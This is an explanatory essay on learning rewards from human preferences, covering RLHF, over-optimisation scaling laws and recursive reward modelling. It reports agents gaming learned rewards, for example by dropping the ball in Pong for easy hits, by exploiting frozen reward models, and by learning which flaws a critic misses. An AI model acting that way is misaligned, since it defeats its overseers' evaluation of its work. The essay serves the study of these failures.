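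This is good evidence that such games can be solved at a useful size, but weaker evidence that they are better than learning from people's judgements, because Laidlaw and colleagues didn't compare the two. They thought people would find it too hard to judge single actions, such as a step to the left. Leike and colleagues' objection also still applies. The assistant got its prior from a collection of houses that people had built, and its designers knew that the goal was a finished blueprint. For a general assistant, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest using a large collection of written task descriptions, with one language model playing the user and another judging the result, but whoever assembled that collection would be choosing the prior.

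### Which clip is better?

A group from OpenAI and DeepMind took a much simpler approach in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). They describe their method as a special case of cooperative IRL in which the human can only state preferences. They wanted to teach behaviour that people can recognise but not demonstrate, such as the movements of a robot whose body is nothing like ours. They also wanted to use little human time, because an agent may need thousands of hours of practice and nobody can watch and reward all of it.

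The method runs three processes side by side:

1. The agent practises, using reinforcement learning to maximise the reward that a reward model predicts.
2. A person watches pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour and says which is better.
3. The reward model, a neural network, trains on all the comparisons so far.

Each clip lasts one or two seconds. The person can choose either clip, call them equally good, or say that they can't compare them, in which case the program discards the pair.

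The reward model never sees a correct reward, so it needs a link between rewards and choices. Let S₁ and S₂ be the sums of its predicted rewards over the two clips. Christiano and colleagues assume that the probability of preferring clip 1 is

P(1 over 2) = exp(S₁) / [exp(S₁) + exp(S₂)] = 1 / (1 + exp(−(S₁ − S₂)))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 to rank things from paired comparisons. The chance that a person chooses one clip over the other depends only on the gap between the sums. With a gap of 0 they are equally likely to choose either clip, and with a gap of 2 they choose the better one 88 percent of the time. Chess ratings work similarly, with the difference between two players' Elo ratings giving the chance that one will beat the other.

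Training adjusts the network to make the observed answers as probable as possible. For each comparison, let μ₁ and μ₂ be 1 and 0 if the person chose clip 1, 0 and 1 if they chose clip 2, and one half each for a tie. The network minimises

loss = −Σ [ μ₁ log P(1 over 2) + μ₂ log P(2 over 1) ]

where the sum runs over all comparisons. If the model predicts a gap of 2 and the person agrees, the loss is −log 0.88, or about 0.13. If the person disagrees, it is −log 0.12, or about 2.13, and the training pushes the two sums closer together.

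The formula makes mistakes vanishingly rare when one clip is far better. Real people sometimes press the wrong key however obvious the answer is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume a 10 percent chance that an answer is random, which replaces P with 0.9P + 0.05. The table shows what this does when a person contradicts the model:

| Predicted gap | Chance of choosing the better clip | Same, with 10% random answers | Loss if the person chooses the other clip | Same, with 10% random answers |
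|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 88% | 84% | 2.13 | 1.85 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 94.4% | 5.01 | 2.88 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 95.0% | 10.00 | 2.99 |

The allowance limits the loss from any single answer to about 3. Without it, one slip of the finger on an obvious pair could outweigh dozens of good answers.

To choose which pairs to show, the program trains three reward models, each on a different random sample of the comparisons. It draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs and picks those for which the three models' predictions differ most. This is a rough way to find informative pairs, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing at random.

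Comparisons also don't fully determine the reward. Adding the same amount to it at every step changes both sums equally, so people's answers can't reveal the change. The program therefore rescales the predicted rewards to have an average of zero and a fixed spread. Researchers later worked out more exactly what comparisons can identify about a reward.

### Backflips, robots and Atari

In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat it after 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Christiano and colleagues also taught a simulated "half-cheetah" to move forward on one leg with 800 comparisons, and a car in the driving game Enduro to keep level with the traffic with about 1,300. It would be hard to write a reward function for any of these behaviours, so there was no score to check them against. The researchers who gave the feedback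 also judged the results by watching.

Tasks with a known score provide a firmer test, because the researchers could hide the score from the agent and use it to grade the agent afterwards. They also used the score to generate artificial comparisons, in which a program always preferred the clip with the higher score. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. Human answers were usually only slightly less useful than artificial ones. With 1,400 artificial comparisons, the agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward, perhaps because the reward model learned to give reward for behaviour that usually leads to a reward later.

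The seven Atari games were harder. In Pong and BeamRider, agents trained on 3,300 artificial comparisons matched or nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning. In Breakout and Space Invaders, they improved a great deal but did not match it. With 5,500 human comparisons, the agent failed to get past the first level of Q*bert, possibly because one or two seconds of that game are confusing to watch. But in Enduro, training on human comparisons worked better than training on the true score. An agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, and the judges gave it credit for getting closer to doing so.

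Contractors needed three to five seconds per comparison, and the experiments with human feedback took between half an hour and five hours of their time. People gave feedback on less than 1 percent of the agent's experience. For an Atari game, the researchers estimated the labour at about $36 at the US minimum wage and the computing at about $25, so there was little to gain from asking for fewer comparisons. The results with human feedback come from single runs, and for two of the robotics tasks one of the researchers made the comparisons.

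They chose comparisons over numerical scores because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons. On the robotics tasks, learning from comparisons also worked much better than learning from exact scores, which vary widely in size. On the Atari games, neither method was consistently better.

### The same inference from different evidence

A preference between two clips is much the same kind of evidence as a choice between two roads. The driver who loses 0.5 reward for every minute on the road takes the 10-minute road instead of the 12-minute one on 73 percent of trips. If we show her recordings of both trips and ask which was better, the reward gap is 1, and the Bradley–Terry model also gives a 73 percent chance that she prefers the shorter trip. In both cases an observer assumes Boltzmann rationality and infers the reward from her choices.

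The set of options is different, though. Maximum entropy IRL treats a demonstration as a choice from every path the person could have taken, so the program must work out all those paths and how they would have turned out. In a comparison, the alternatives are on the screen, so the reward model can learn from them without knowing how the environment works or solving a planning problem after each adjustment.

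It also matters less whether the person understands the environment. IRL infers the wrong preferences from the driver who avoids the bridge because she wrongly believes it is always jammed. But if she watches a recording of the bridge route, she can see that it takes 10 minutes, so her false belief doesn't distort her judgement of the result. People also make mistakes when judging, and the Bradley–Terry model treats those as random too.

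The most important practical difference is that an agent trained on people's judgments of results can become better than its teacher. Working out which of many earlier actions led to a good result is often the hardest part of a task. Demonstrators and people who grade single actions have to solve that problem themselves, but someone who judges only results can leave it to the reinforcement learning algorithm.

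In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) first trained agents to imitate an expert game tester, then improved them with up to 6,800 comparisons. In Pong, the tester lost by 8 points on average and never won, while the agent won by about 19. In Enduro, the tester averaged 641 points and never scored more than 803, while the agent reached about 1,200. An agent trained without the demonstrations reached 1,600 in Enduro, so learning from the tester lowered the agent's score in that game.

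These comparisons came from a program with access to the score, so they are a best case. When people judged Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes gained by letting the ball drop and getting an easy hit on the restart. An agent can outperform its teacher, but this is far from guaranteed. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the agent never learned to come up for air, so it averaged about 500 points, while the tester averaged over 74,000.

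Demonstrations still helped where good results are hard to reach by chance. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, training on comparisons alone made no progress, because the judge never saw anything worth preferring. Across the games, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play.

Leike and colleagues base their research agenda on the assumption that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. They acknowledge that checking the answer to a yes-or-no question can be as hard as finding it, but argue that the assumption holds if the user also asks for an explanation. Leike and colleagues propose recursive reward modelling for tasks whose results people can't judge alone.

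### Language models as reward learners

Training a language model from preferences uses the same steps, with written answers in place of clips. People compare two answers to the same prompt, a reward model learns from the comparisons, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to score well. The usual name is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. Developers normally add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, so the new policy π maximises

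E[r̂(x, y)] − (1/β) KL(π, π₀)

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, r̂ the predicted reward and π₀ the original model. KL stands for the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average of log(π/π₀) over the new model's answers, which is 0 if nothing has changed. The best policy is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(β r̂(x, y))

This is the exponential formula from maximum entropy IRL again, except that the original model's habits now weight the options. It also works in reverse. Taking logarithms gives

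r̂(x, y) = (1/β) log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + a constant for each prompt

so we can read a reward off any trained language model by comparing it with the model it started from. With β = 1, an answer that has become twice as likely has an implied reward 0.69 higher than one whose probability hasn't changed. *Direct preference optimisation*, a 2023 method by Rafael Rafailov and colleagues, puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry model and trains the language model on the comparisons directly. It has no separate reward model, but it is still fitting a reward to people's choices.

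Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this ties the reward too closely to one policy. If the preferences exist only in a language model's weights, nobody can inspect or correct them, or reuse them for the next model. They make a similar complaint about ordinary IRL and RLHF, in which the reward and the policy adapt to each other during training. They propose learning a separate reward from expert data alone, with no agent involved, then having people and automated testers search it for flaws and fix them.

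The position paper reports no benchmark results, and there are two reasons to doubt its proposal. Rewarding an agent for resembling expert data gives it no incentive to outperform the experts, unless the later corrections provide one. The Atari experiments also suggest that it helps to train the reward alongside the agent.

### Over-optimisation

Christiano and colleagues tried collecting all their comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, the resulting agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves. The reward model had captured only part of the goal because the clips showed only how the agent behaved early in training.

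Ibarz and colleagues tested this more directly by taking reward models from successful training runs, freezing them, and using them to train new agents from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better than the old ones in any game, and they did far worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those games the predicted reward rose sharply while the true score collapsed, because the agents had found behaviour that the model overrated, a problem known as *over-optimisation*. When people kept giving feedback during training, they saw this behaviour as soon as it became common and marked it down. The researchers found lasting failures only with frozen models.

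A reward model can be accurate on average and still fail in this way. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, explains that optimisation concentrates on answers whose reward the model greatly overestimates. Suppose one answer in 1,000 has a flaw that the reward model scores above any good answer. If a program generates 10 answers and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward, it has a 1 percent chance of keeping a flawed one. If it generates 10,000, it is almost certain to do so. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a real case in which a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers that contained apologies, and the language model kept apologising until the training collapsed.

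Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect systematically. Measuring it with people would have taken an enormous number of judgements, so they let a "gold-standard" reward model play the part of the human. It labelled the comparisons, smaller models learned from those labels, and the researchers then optimised against the smaller models and checked the results with the gold standard. Let d be the square root of the divergence from the original language model. For reinforcement learning, the gold-standard reward followed the curve

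R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data (this β is unrelated to the one above). The reward rises at first, peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and then falls. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, for example, the peak is at d ≈ 4.5 with a reward of about 1.8, and by d ≈ 12 the whole gain has gone. The smaller model's predicted reward gives no warning, since it keeps rising throughout.

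The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that the same curve fits results from direct preference optimisation and related methods when GPT-4 judged the outputs.

Gao and colleagues had no simple rule for how the amount of preference data affects the peak. The best measurement so far is in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026). They used a model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and trained reward models with between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they generated 8,192 answers, used the reward model to pick the best answer from increasingly large samples, and recorded where the gold-standard reward peaked.

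The peak grew extremely slowly, roughly in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises that square root from 2.5 to 3.6, and raising it by the same amount again would take about 1.2 billion. For the smallest reward model, this curve explained 99.2 percent of the variation, against 57 percent for a straight line. The plain logarithm explained 99.0 percent, and on that curve the next equal improvement would take 150 million comparisons. For the larger models, with error-free labels, the square root fitted significantly better.

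Aouad and colleagues also derive the pattern from a simple model in which the true quality of answers follows a bell curve with spread σ. If M is the number of comparisons, K the permitted divergence and p the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt, the average gain is at most

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

More optimisation helps while K is the smaller term. Beyond that point, the comparisons provide no more information, and extra optimisation can only exploit the reward model's errors. The permitted divergence should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling them justifies an increase of only about 0.7. The experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training a new one, and used a reward model as the judge. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work.

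## 2018: the proposal for recursive reward modelling

Collecting more comparisons doesn't help if the people making them can't tell which result is better. Most people can watch two backflips and pick the better one, but few could do the same with two computer chip designs. Leike and colleagues list other outcomes that people struggle to evaluate alone, including machine code, a company's computer network, a folded protein, and the delayed effects of introducing a new gene into an ecosystem.

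In November 2018, Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling (RRM), which would train AI assistants on easier jobs and then use those assistants to help people judge harder ones. They presented it as a research direction, warned that it was not "a plan that, when executed, achieves agent alignment", and set out the questions that would show whether reward modelling could cope with the harder jobs. Thirteen months later, Leike said in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), that the recursive part was still "only in the idea stage".

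### Two assumptions

The proposal's first assumption is that a machine can learn a user's intentions "to a sufficiently high accuracy". Leike and colleagues argue that most people manage to learn what others want, and that neural networks with enough labelled examples already learn concepts that are hard to define, such as the difference between pictures of cats and dogs.

A suitable reward function certainly exists. For example, a function could reward an agent only if the record of its behaviour appears on a list of every possible record the user would accept. The best policy would then be to behave acceptably. But nobody can write that list, so reward modelling depends on whether a model can learn a good enough approximation of the function from a practical number of judgements.

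The comparison with cats and dogs also makes learning a user's intentions look a little easier than it is. Nearly everyone agrees on which pictures show cats, so a wrong label is easy to spot. But labels for a user's intentions come from the user, whose reliability is in question. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems apply to these labels too, because choosing between two clips is a kind of behaviour.

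The other assumption, which ordinary reward modelling also makes, is that for many tasks evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. RRM also relies on this to make each assistant's task simpler than the one it helps to evaluate. If judging work were as hard as producing it, the assistant would have to be as capable as the agent it was assessing, and the user would have no easier task to start with.

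The assumption has plausible exceptions. A programmer might write a short program in an hour, while a reviewer needs a week to be sure that no input can crash it. Researchers have since tested the assumption in experiments.

### What it keeps from inverse reinforcement learning

Leike and colleagues keep the central idea of IRL, that a machine infers a hidden reward function from evidence, but they don't limit the evidence to behaviour. Users can still demonstrate a task, but they can also compare or score results, show examples of a finished job or explain what they want in words.

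Leike and colleagues give two familiar objections to inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Many different rewards can explain the same behaviour, and behaviour is an inefficient way to communicate a reward. Cooperative IRL addresses the inefficiency, but its solution requires the user to follow a particular strategy, and Leike and colleagues object that nobody can prescribe exactly how users should interact with an agent.

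An agent with a perfect reward model may still fail because it explores too little or stops learning too early. Leike and colleagues use IRL to describe this kind of failure. They define the *reward-result gap* as the difference between the reward model and the reward function that perfect IRL would infer from the agent's behaviour. Suppose an agent in the two rooms has a reward model that correctly favours B, but never discovers that the green button leads there. It stays in A, so an observer who assumes optimal behaviour would conclude that it prefers A. More feedback about B would not close this gap, because the reward model is already right.

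### The recursion, step by step

The user first trains an agent, A₁, by ordinary reward modelling on a task whose results they can judge directly. A₁ then helps the user evaluate a second agent, A₂, during its training. In general, agent A₍ₖ₋₁₎ helps the user train agent Aₖ. A₍ₖ₋₁₎ might look up background information, summarise long documents, interpret what is happening inside Aₖ, or solve a smaller problem for the user. The user still gives the feedback that trains Aₖ's reward model.

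In the 2019 interview, Leike explained how this might work for an agent that designs computer chips:

1. The user lists what matters about a chip, such as how fast it calculates and how hot it gets.
2. Each item becomes a job for another agent, such as writing a report on the chip's thermal properties.
3. If the user can't judge that report either, they break its evaluation down in the same way, until they reach jobs they can judge directly.
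4. The user trains agents for those bottom jobs first, uses them to judge the agents one level up, and continues up to the chip designer.
5. A single reward model learns to predict the verdict of all these assistants and people together, so that nobody has to consult them every time the chip designer tries something.

Each level can therefore have several agents, with people giving feedback throughout. Leike and colleagues compare this to a company in which managers evaluate only the people who report to them. They also suggest that training all the agents at once, possibly as copies of one model, may work better in practice, so that the assistants practise on the kind of work they will have to judge.

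The user does a smaller share of the evaluation as levels are added. Leike expected that people could handle many tasks using three to five levels, with a human expert deciding how to divide up each evaluation. For tasks that need more levels, even the expert might not know which questions to ask.

### Judging a novel in parts

Leike and colleagues' main example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel every time the agent needs feedback would be slow and expensive. Instead, assistants summarise the plot and the characters' development, check the spelling and grammar, and assess how well the prose flows. Most educated people could do these jobs, even if they couldn't write a good novel. To train the plot assistant, the user might read one chapter and say which of two summaries is more accurate. Later, when the author agent produces two drafts, the user compares the assistants'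 reports and picks the better draft.

Something will go wrong if the list of checks is incomplete. Suppose the user also cares about originality, but no assistant checks it. Here are two drafts, with each quality marked out of 10:

| | Plot | Spelling and grammar | Characters | Prose | Originality | Total of checked qualities | Total of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 28 | 35 |
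| Draft 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 32 |

The second draft copies a famous book and polishes it. It scores four points higher than the first draft on the assistants' reports, although the user would prefer the first draft by three points. An author agent trained on these reports has no reason to be original and will give up originality whenever that improves anything else. Leike and colleagues warn that an agent might push a neglected quality in an arbitrary direction, which can also happen with hand-written rewards.

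They suggest having one agent propose a list of checks and another point out what the list omits. Feedback on the list could also come from later real-world results, such as whether readers finish the book. Both ideas seem sensible, but the second agent can also miss things. In 2019 Leike thought that training agents to divide up evaluations was very far off.

Their other example is an agent that runs experiments and writes a research paper, which a second agent reviews. In the talk slides *Scalable agent alignment*, Leike (2019) divided the review into questions such as whether the paper is well written and novel and whether its experiments and proofs are correct. Scientists routinely review each other's papers, so people already have long experience of evaluating work they might not have been able to produce.

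### Was it new?

Vika (2018) announced the proposal on the discussion site LessWrong in *New safety research agenda*. Wei Dai, a regular participant in the site's AI safety debates, asked in the comments whether it was just part of Paul Christiano's research programme, since Christiano had already suggested applying reward modelling recursively. Wei Dai was pleased that Christiano's ideas would get more attention, but disappointed that DeepMind seemed unlikely to offer a separate approach that might work if Christiano's failed.

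Leike replied that he was "not entirely sure" how the two were related. His team had understood Christiano's *iterated amplification* as something narrower, in which a machine imitates an expert's reasoning. Christiano explained that he meant any method that alternates between two steps. *Amplification* makes an agent more capable, typically by giving parts of a task to several copies of it, and *distillation* trains a new agent to do efficiently what the amplified system does. He agreed that RRM fitted this description, but understood that its inventors had arrived at it mostly independently. The recursion itself was therefore not new. Leike and colleagues' main contribution was to work out what it would involve for agents that act in the world, and to list many things that could go wrong.

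*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) tested a version of amplification that differs from RRM. A person splits a question into smaller ones, copies of the model answer those, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly. Leike and colleagues illustrate this kind of reasoning by estimating how many pineapples there are in Denmark. If there are 6 million Danes who each eat one pineapple a year, and pineapples spend two weeks in storage, the answer is about 230,000. With this method, the person has to know how to split up the problem itself, whereas a user of RRM only has to split up the evaluation. An agent trained by RRM can therefore find solutions that nobody involved would have thought of.

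The disadvantage is that an agent trained this way can also learn to exploit its evaluators. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that most alignment schemes depend on helper systems and have problems if those helpers have weaknesses. According to the essay, amplification by imitation is less vulnerable, since the worst an imitator normally does is copy its examples too closely.

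The proposal also resembles *debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei had suggested six months earlier in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two agents argue about a question in short statements, and a person decides which of them said the most true and useful things. One agent's gain is the other's loss, and the method relies on lying being harder than refuting a lie. In RRM, an assistant instead helps evaluate something another agent has done, and its help need not be an argument or even text. Leike saw the main difference as one of emphasis, because his team wanted to train agents that take sequences of actions, while researchers working on amplification and debate concentrated on answering questions.

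### A plan that survives every objection

Irving and colleagues also introduced an analogy that Leike and colleagues use to explain how far the recursion might reach. It comes from complexity theory, which studies how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. A computer can solve problems in the class P in *polynomial time*, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size. For problems in the class NP, a computer can at least check a proposed solution in polynomial time. One example is finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. Checking a proposed trip is quick, but finding one can take exponentially long with known methods.

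Ordinary reward modelling resembles NP. The agent proposes a behaviour x, and the user either approves of it or doesn't. If φ(x) means that the user approves, the agent is looking for a way to make this statement true:

∃x φ(x)

The symbol ∃ means "there exists". With an assistant, the statement becomes

∃x ∀y φ(x, y)

where ∀ means "for every". A₂ proposes a plan x, and A₁ replies with the most serious objection y that it can find. The user then decides whether the plan is still acceptable in view of the objection. When a commenter on LessWrong could not see what this formula had to do with dividing up an evaluation, Leike described it as a game, in which the planner wins if the plan passes and the critic wins if it fails.

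Suppose there are 1,000 possible plans and 1,000 possible objections to each. Checking every combination would take a million judgements. But if A₁ always finds a fatal objection when there is one, and A₂ always finds a plan that has none, the user only has to judge one plan against one objection. A plan that survives the most serious objection would also survive the other 999.

Each further level of recursion adds another "there exists" or "for every", such as a reply to the objection. Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect players and a suitable judge who needs only polynomial time, such exchanges can settle any problem in PSPACE, provided the number of turns can grow with the size of the question. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes perfect play in a game of Go with a limited number of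 moves.

Leike and colleagues are encouraged that most researchers believe P and NP are different, which would mean that some problems are harder to solve than to check. They also argue that the recursion might cover a very wide range of tasks, because mathematicians can express nearly every statement they care about with a finite number of these alternations.

Neither conclusion is much help with novels or company strategies. A difference between P and NP wouldn't show which everyday tasks are easier to check than to do. The formulas also depend on the user giving a reliable verdict once the right objection has been raised. Leike himself named moral philosophy as a probable exception. People could judge whether an AI's book on ethics was novel or interesting, but he did not know how they would judge whether it had changed their values for the better.

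Irving and colleagues call these arguments "analogies only", and Christiano pointed out in the LessWrong discussion that real agents don't find the best option at each step. Suppose A₁ spots 90 percent of fatal flaws. If A₂ proposed flawed plans at random, one in ten of them would pass, but A₂'s training rewards it for getting plans approved, so it will tend to learn which flaws A₁ misses, and a much larger share could pass.

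Later theory has relaxed the requirement that players be perfect. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes games in which the side arguing for the correct answer can expect to do better than its opponent even when its own computing time is limited. Human judges are also a problem. Irving and colleagues worried about *belief bias*, people's tendency to accept an argument because they already agree with its conclusion. For example, a user who likes a plan may dismiss a good objection to it.

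### Arguing by induction

Leike and colleagues suggest that, under certain conditions, one could argue that every agent in the series is aligned, much as mathematicians prove statements about all the natural numbers:

- The user can judge A₁'s work directly, so reward modelling makes A₁ aligned.
- If A₍ₖ₋₁₎ is aligned, then the user can judge Aₖ's work with its help, so reward modelling makes Aₖ aligned too.

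If both statements hold, then A₂ is aligned because A₁ is, A₃ because A₂ is, and so on without limit. The argument depends on reward modelling working at a single level, which over-optimisation already puts in doubt, and on the help being good enough. In the LessWrong discussion, Christiano listed similar conditions for iterated amplification, including that the amplified system must be smart enough to properly supervise the agent it trains.

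The weak point of the inductive argument is that a trained assistant is only approximately right, whereas each step of a mathematical induction is exact. If A₁ makes a few mistakes, A₂ learns from slightly wrong feedback and may make more. Leike and colleagues call it an important open question whether such errors accumulate, and say that the argument works only if there is some limit to them.

To see what is at stake, suppose that a fully informed user would make a large number of relevant judgements about a piece of work, and that each level passes on 95 percent of them correctly. If the errors are independent and nothing repairs them, the share that survives five levels is 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent. Other assumptions give very different results:

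| How errors behave | Correct after 5 levels | Correct after 20 levels |
|---|---|---|
| Independent at each level | 77% | 36% |
| Every level gets the same judgements wrong | 95% | 95% |
| Every level gets different judgements wrong | 75% | 0% |
| Each level repairs half the errors it inherits | 91% | 91% |
| Three independent assistants vote at each level | 96% | 86% |
| Three identical assistants vote at each level | 77% | 36% |

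With repairs, if c is the share of correct judgements at one level, the share at the next is 0.95c + 0.5(1 − c). As levels are added, this share settles at about 91 percent, which is the kind of limit the inductive argument requires. Voting only slows the decline, because even with three independent assistants, whose majority is correct 99.3 percent of the time, the remaining errors still add up.

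If every level makes the same mistakes, they do damage only once, but voting among assistants on the same level doesn't help if they all make the same mistakes. Leike and colleagues suggest using groups of agents to dampen errors, and also mention that all the agents might be copies of one model. Copies would probably share many of the same mistakes, so the two ideas don't combine well. Leike and colleagues also suggest training agents specifically to look for mistakes, which seems more promising.

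Some experimental evidence comes from iterated amplification. In one test, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei gave a neural network a rule for shuffling 64 items and asked where an item would end up after up to 63 shuffles. To work out the effect of 20 shuffles, the system predicted where the item would be after 10, then where it would be after 10 more. Answers at each greater depth were slightly less accurate than the answers they relied on, because several of those had to be right. But the drop in accuracy was small enough for the method to learn this task and four similar ones almost as quickly as a network trained on the correct answers.

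These conditions made it easier to keep errors small. A hand-written program, rather than a person, split up the questions, and the most basic questions always received correct answers. The program could also mark an answer as unknown when the answers to the smaller questions contradicted each other. Someone comparing reports on a novel has none of these safeguards.

The table's figures are also optimistic because they are calculated as if the wrong 5 percent were random, when over-optimisation would steer agents towards those errors. Even rare errors may be serious, since a chip designer could get 99 out of 100 judgements right and still produce a chip that catches fire.

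### Are users safe judges?

Wei Dai also asked on LessWrong about the people at the bottom of this structure. He argued that a person's judgement is reliable only in a narrow range of familiar circumstances, and that a very capable AI might change the user's surroundings so quickly that the user's approval would no longer mean much. He compared this to the trouble machine learning systems have with inputs unlike their training data.

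Leike agreed that this was "an obviously important problem". He wrote that users must at least recognise when their judgement isn't reliable, and then ask for help or leave the decision to some other procedure. But he considered the problem outside the scope of the proposal, which focused on aligning one agent with one user because his team thought that was the hardest technical part.

Wei Dai did not think the problem could be divided that way. He imagined a user who is also an AI, with preferences that make sense in ordinary situations and are partly random everywhere else. If an assistant faithfully maximised those preferences and ended up in a situation where they were random, it would be odd to call the assistant aligned with the user. He accepted that solving the easier problem of a reliable user first could be useful, as long as researchers made that assumption clear.

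His objection seems right, and it applies especially to RRM, which is meant to extend people's feedback to work they can't understand alone. Assistants can make unfamiliar work easier to judge by explaining it. But the user must still decide how much weight to give each explanation, and may have no experience with similar cases.

Testing this was difficult in 2019. Leike explained that a good test task has to be too hard for people to evaluate unaided, but easy enough for the AI systems of the day, and few tasks were both. One possibility was chess with an amateur as the judge. Assistants could colour the squares under attack to help the amateur see whether a position was checkmate. But programs could already play chess extremely well, so Leike doubted the result would impress anyone. He also thought there were simpler ways to study how agents cope with mistaken feedback. He left DeepMind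 for OpenAI in early 2021, according to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), another podcast interview.

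## 2021 to 2026: how much behaviour and comparisons can reveal

Recursive reward modelling lets users choose how to give feedback, and Leike and colleagues left open which kind a machine would learn the most from. That depends partly on how much a machine could learn from an unlimited amount of each kind. Ng and Russell had shown in 2000 that the same optimal behaviour is consistent with many rewards. From 2021, theorists worked out exactly which rewards are consistent with the data when people make random errors or compare clips, and how wrong the inferred reward can be when people don't behave as the model assumes.

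### Different rewards, identical behaviour

Suppose a person follows the softmax formula, so the probability of action a in state s is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)). Here Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)], where E[V(s′)] is the average value of the next state. Now pick any function h that gives a number to each state, and change the reward to

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[h(s′)] − h(s)

This is potential shaping, which adversarial IRL also uses, and h is the *potential*. Since the potentials cancel along a path except for −h(s) at the start, the value of each state changes from V(s) to V(s) − h(s), and

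Q′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[h(s′)] − h(s) + γE[V(s′) − h(s′)] = Q(s, a) − h(s)

In any state, every action loses the same amount. The factor exp(−h(s)) appears in both the top and the bottom of the softmax formula and cancels, so the person's choices stay the same.

Cao and colleagues prove that, for a fixed environment, discount factor and noise level, no other rewards produce the same behaviour. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so behaviour supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers. This leaves n degrees of freedom in the rewards, which matches the n values of the potential.

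In the two rooms there are four rewards to find and two probabilities to find them from. Let the potential be 0 in A and 10 in B:

| Room and button | Leads to | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, red | A | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 |
| A, green | B | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 |
| B, red | B | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0 |
| B, green | A | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −9 |

The true reward describes someone who likes being in B, while the shaped reward describes someone who gets nothing from being there but enjoys the trip to B and hates the trip back. With the shaped reward, pressing green in A is worth 9, and pressing red first and green a step later is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The gap is 0.9, as before, so at a noise level of 1 both people press green in A 71 percent of the time. In B, pressing red is worth 0 and pressing green is worth −9 + 8.1 = −0.9, so the gap is again 0.9.

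If h is the value function, the shaped reward in this family is log P(a | s), the logarithm of the probability that the person takes action a in state s. For the two rooms, this gives −0.34 for the usual button and −1.24 for the other one. Van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut (2025) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* that this reward fits any noisy behaviour perfectly. But it implies that the person likes certain buttons wherever they lead, like one of Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate explanations, so a perfect fit is not evidence that a reward is right.

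### After the buttons change

Suppose someone now swaps the two buttons in A, so that green keeps you there and red takes you to B. An agent with the shaped reward gets 9 each time it presses green in A, so it presses green forever. Its shaped return is 9/(1 − 0.9) = 90, but its true return is 0. Pressing red and then staying in B would have earned a true return of 9.

The agent does no better if it starts in B. Pressing green there gives a reward of −9 but leads to A, which is worth 90, so leaving is worth −9 + 0.9 × 90 = 72, while staying is worth 0. The agent therefore leaves the room that the person likes and gets a true return of 1 instead of 10.

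This is compatible with a 1999 proof by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell that potential shaping preserves the best policies in every environment. They attached the shaping to the whole step, including the state it leads to. The 9 then applies to any move from A to B, whichever button causes it, so the agent correctly presses red after the swap. The table above instead attaches the 9 to the green button. Under the old wiring, green in A always led to B, so we can't tell from the person's behaviour which version is right.

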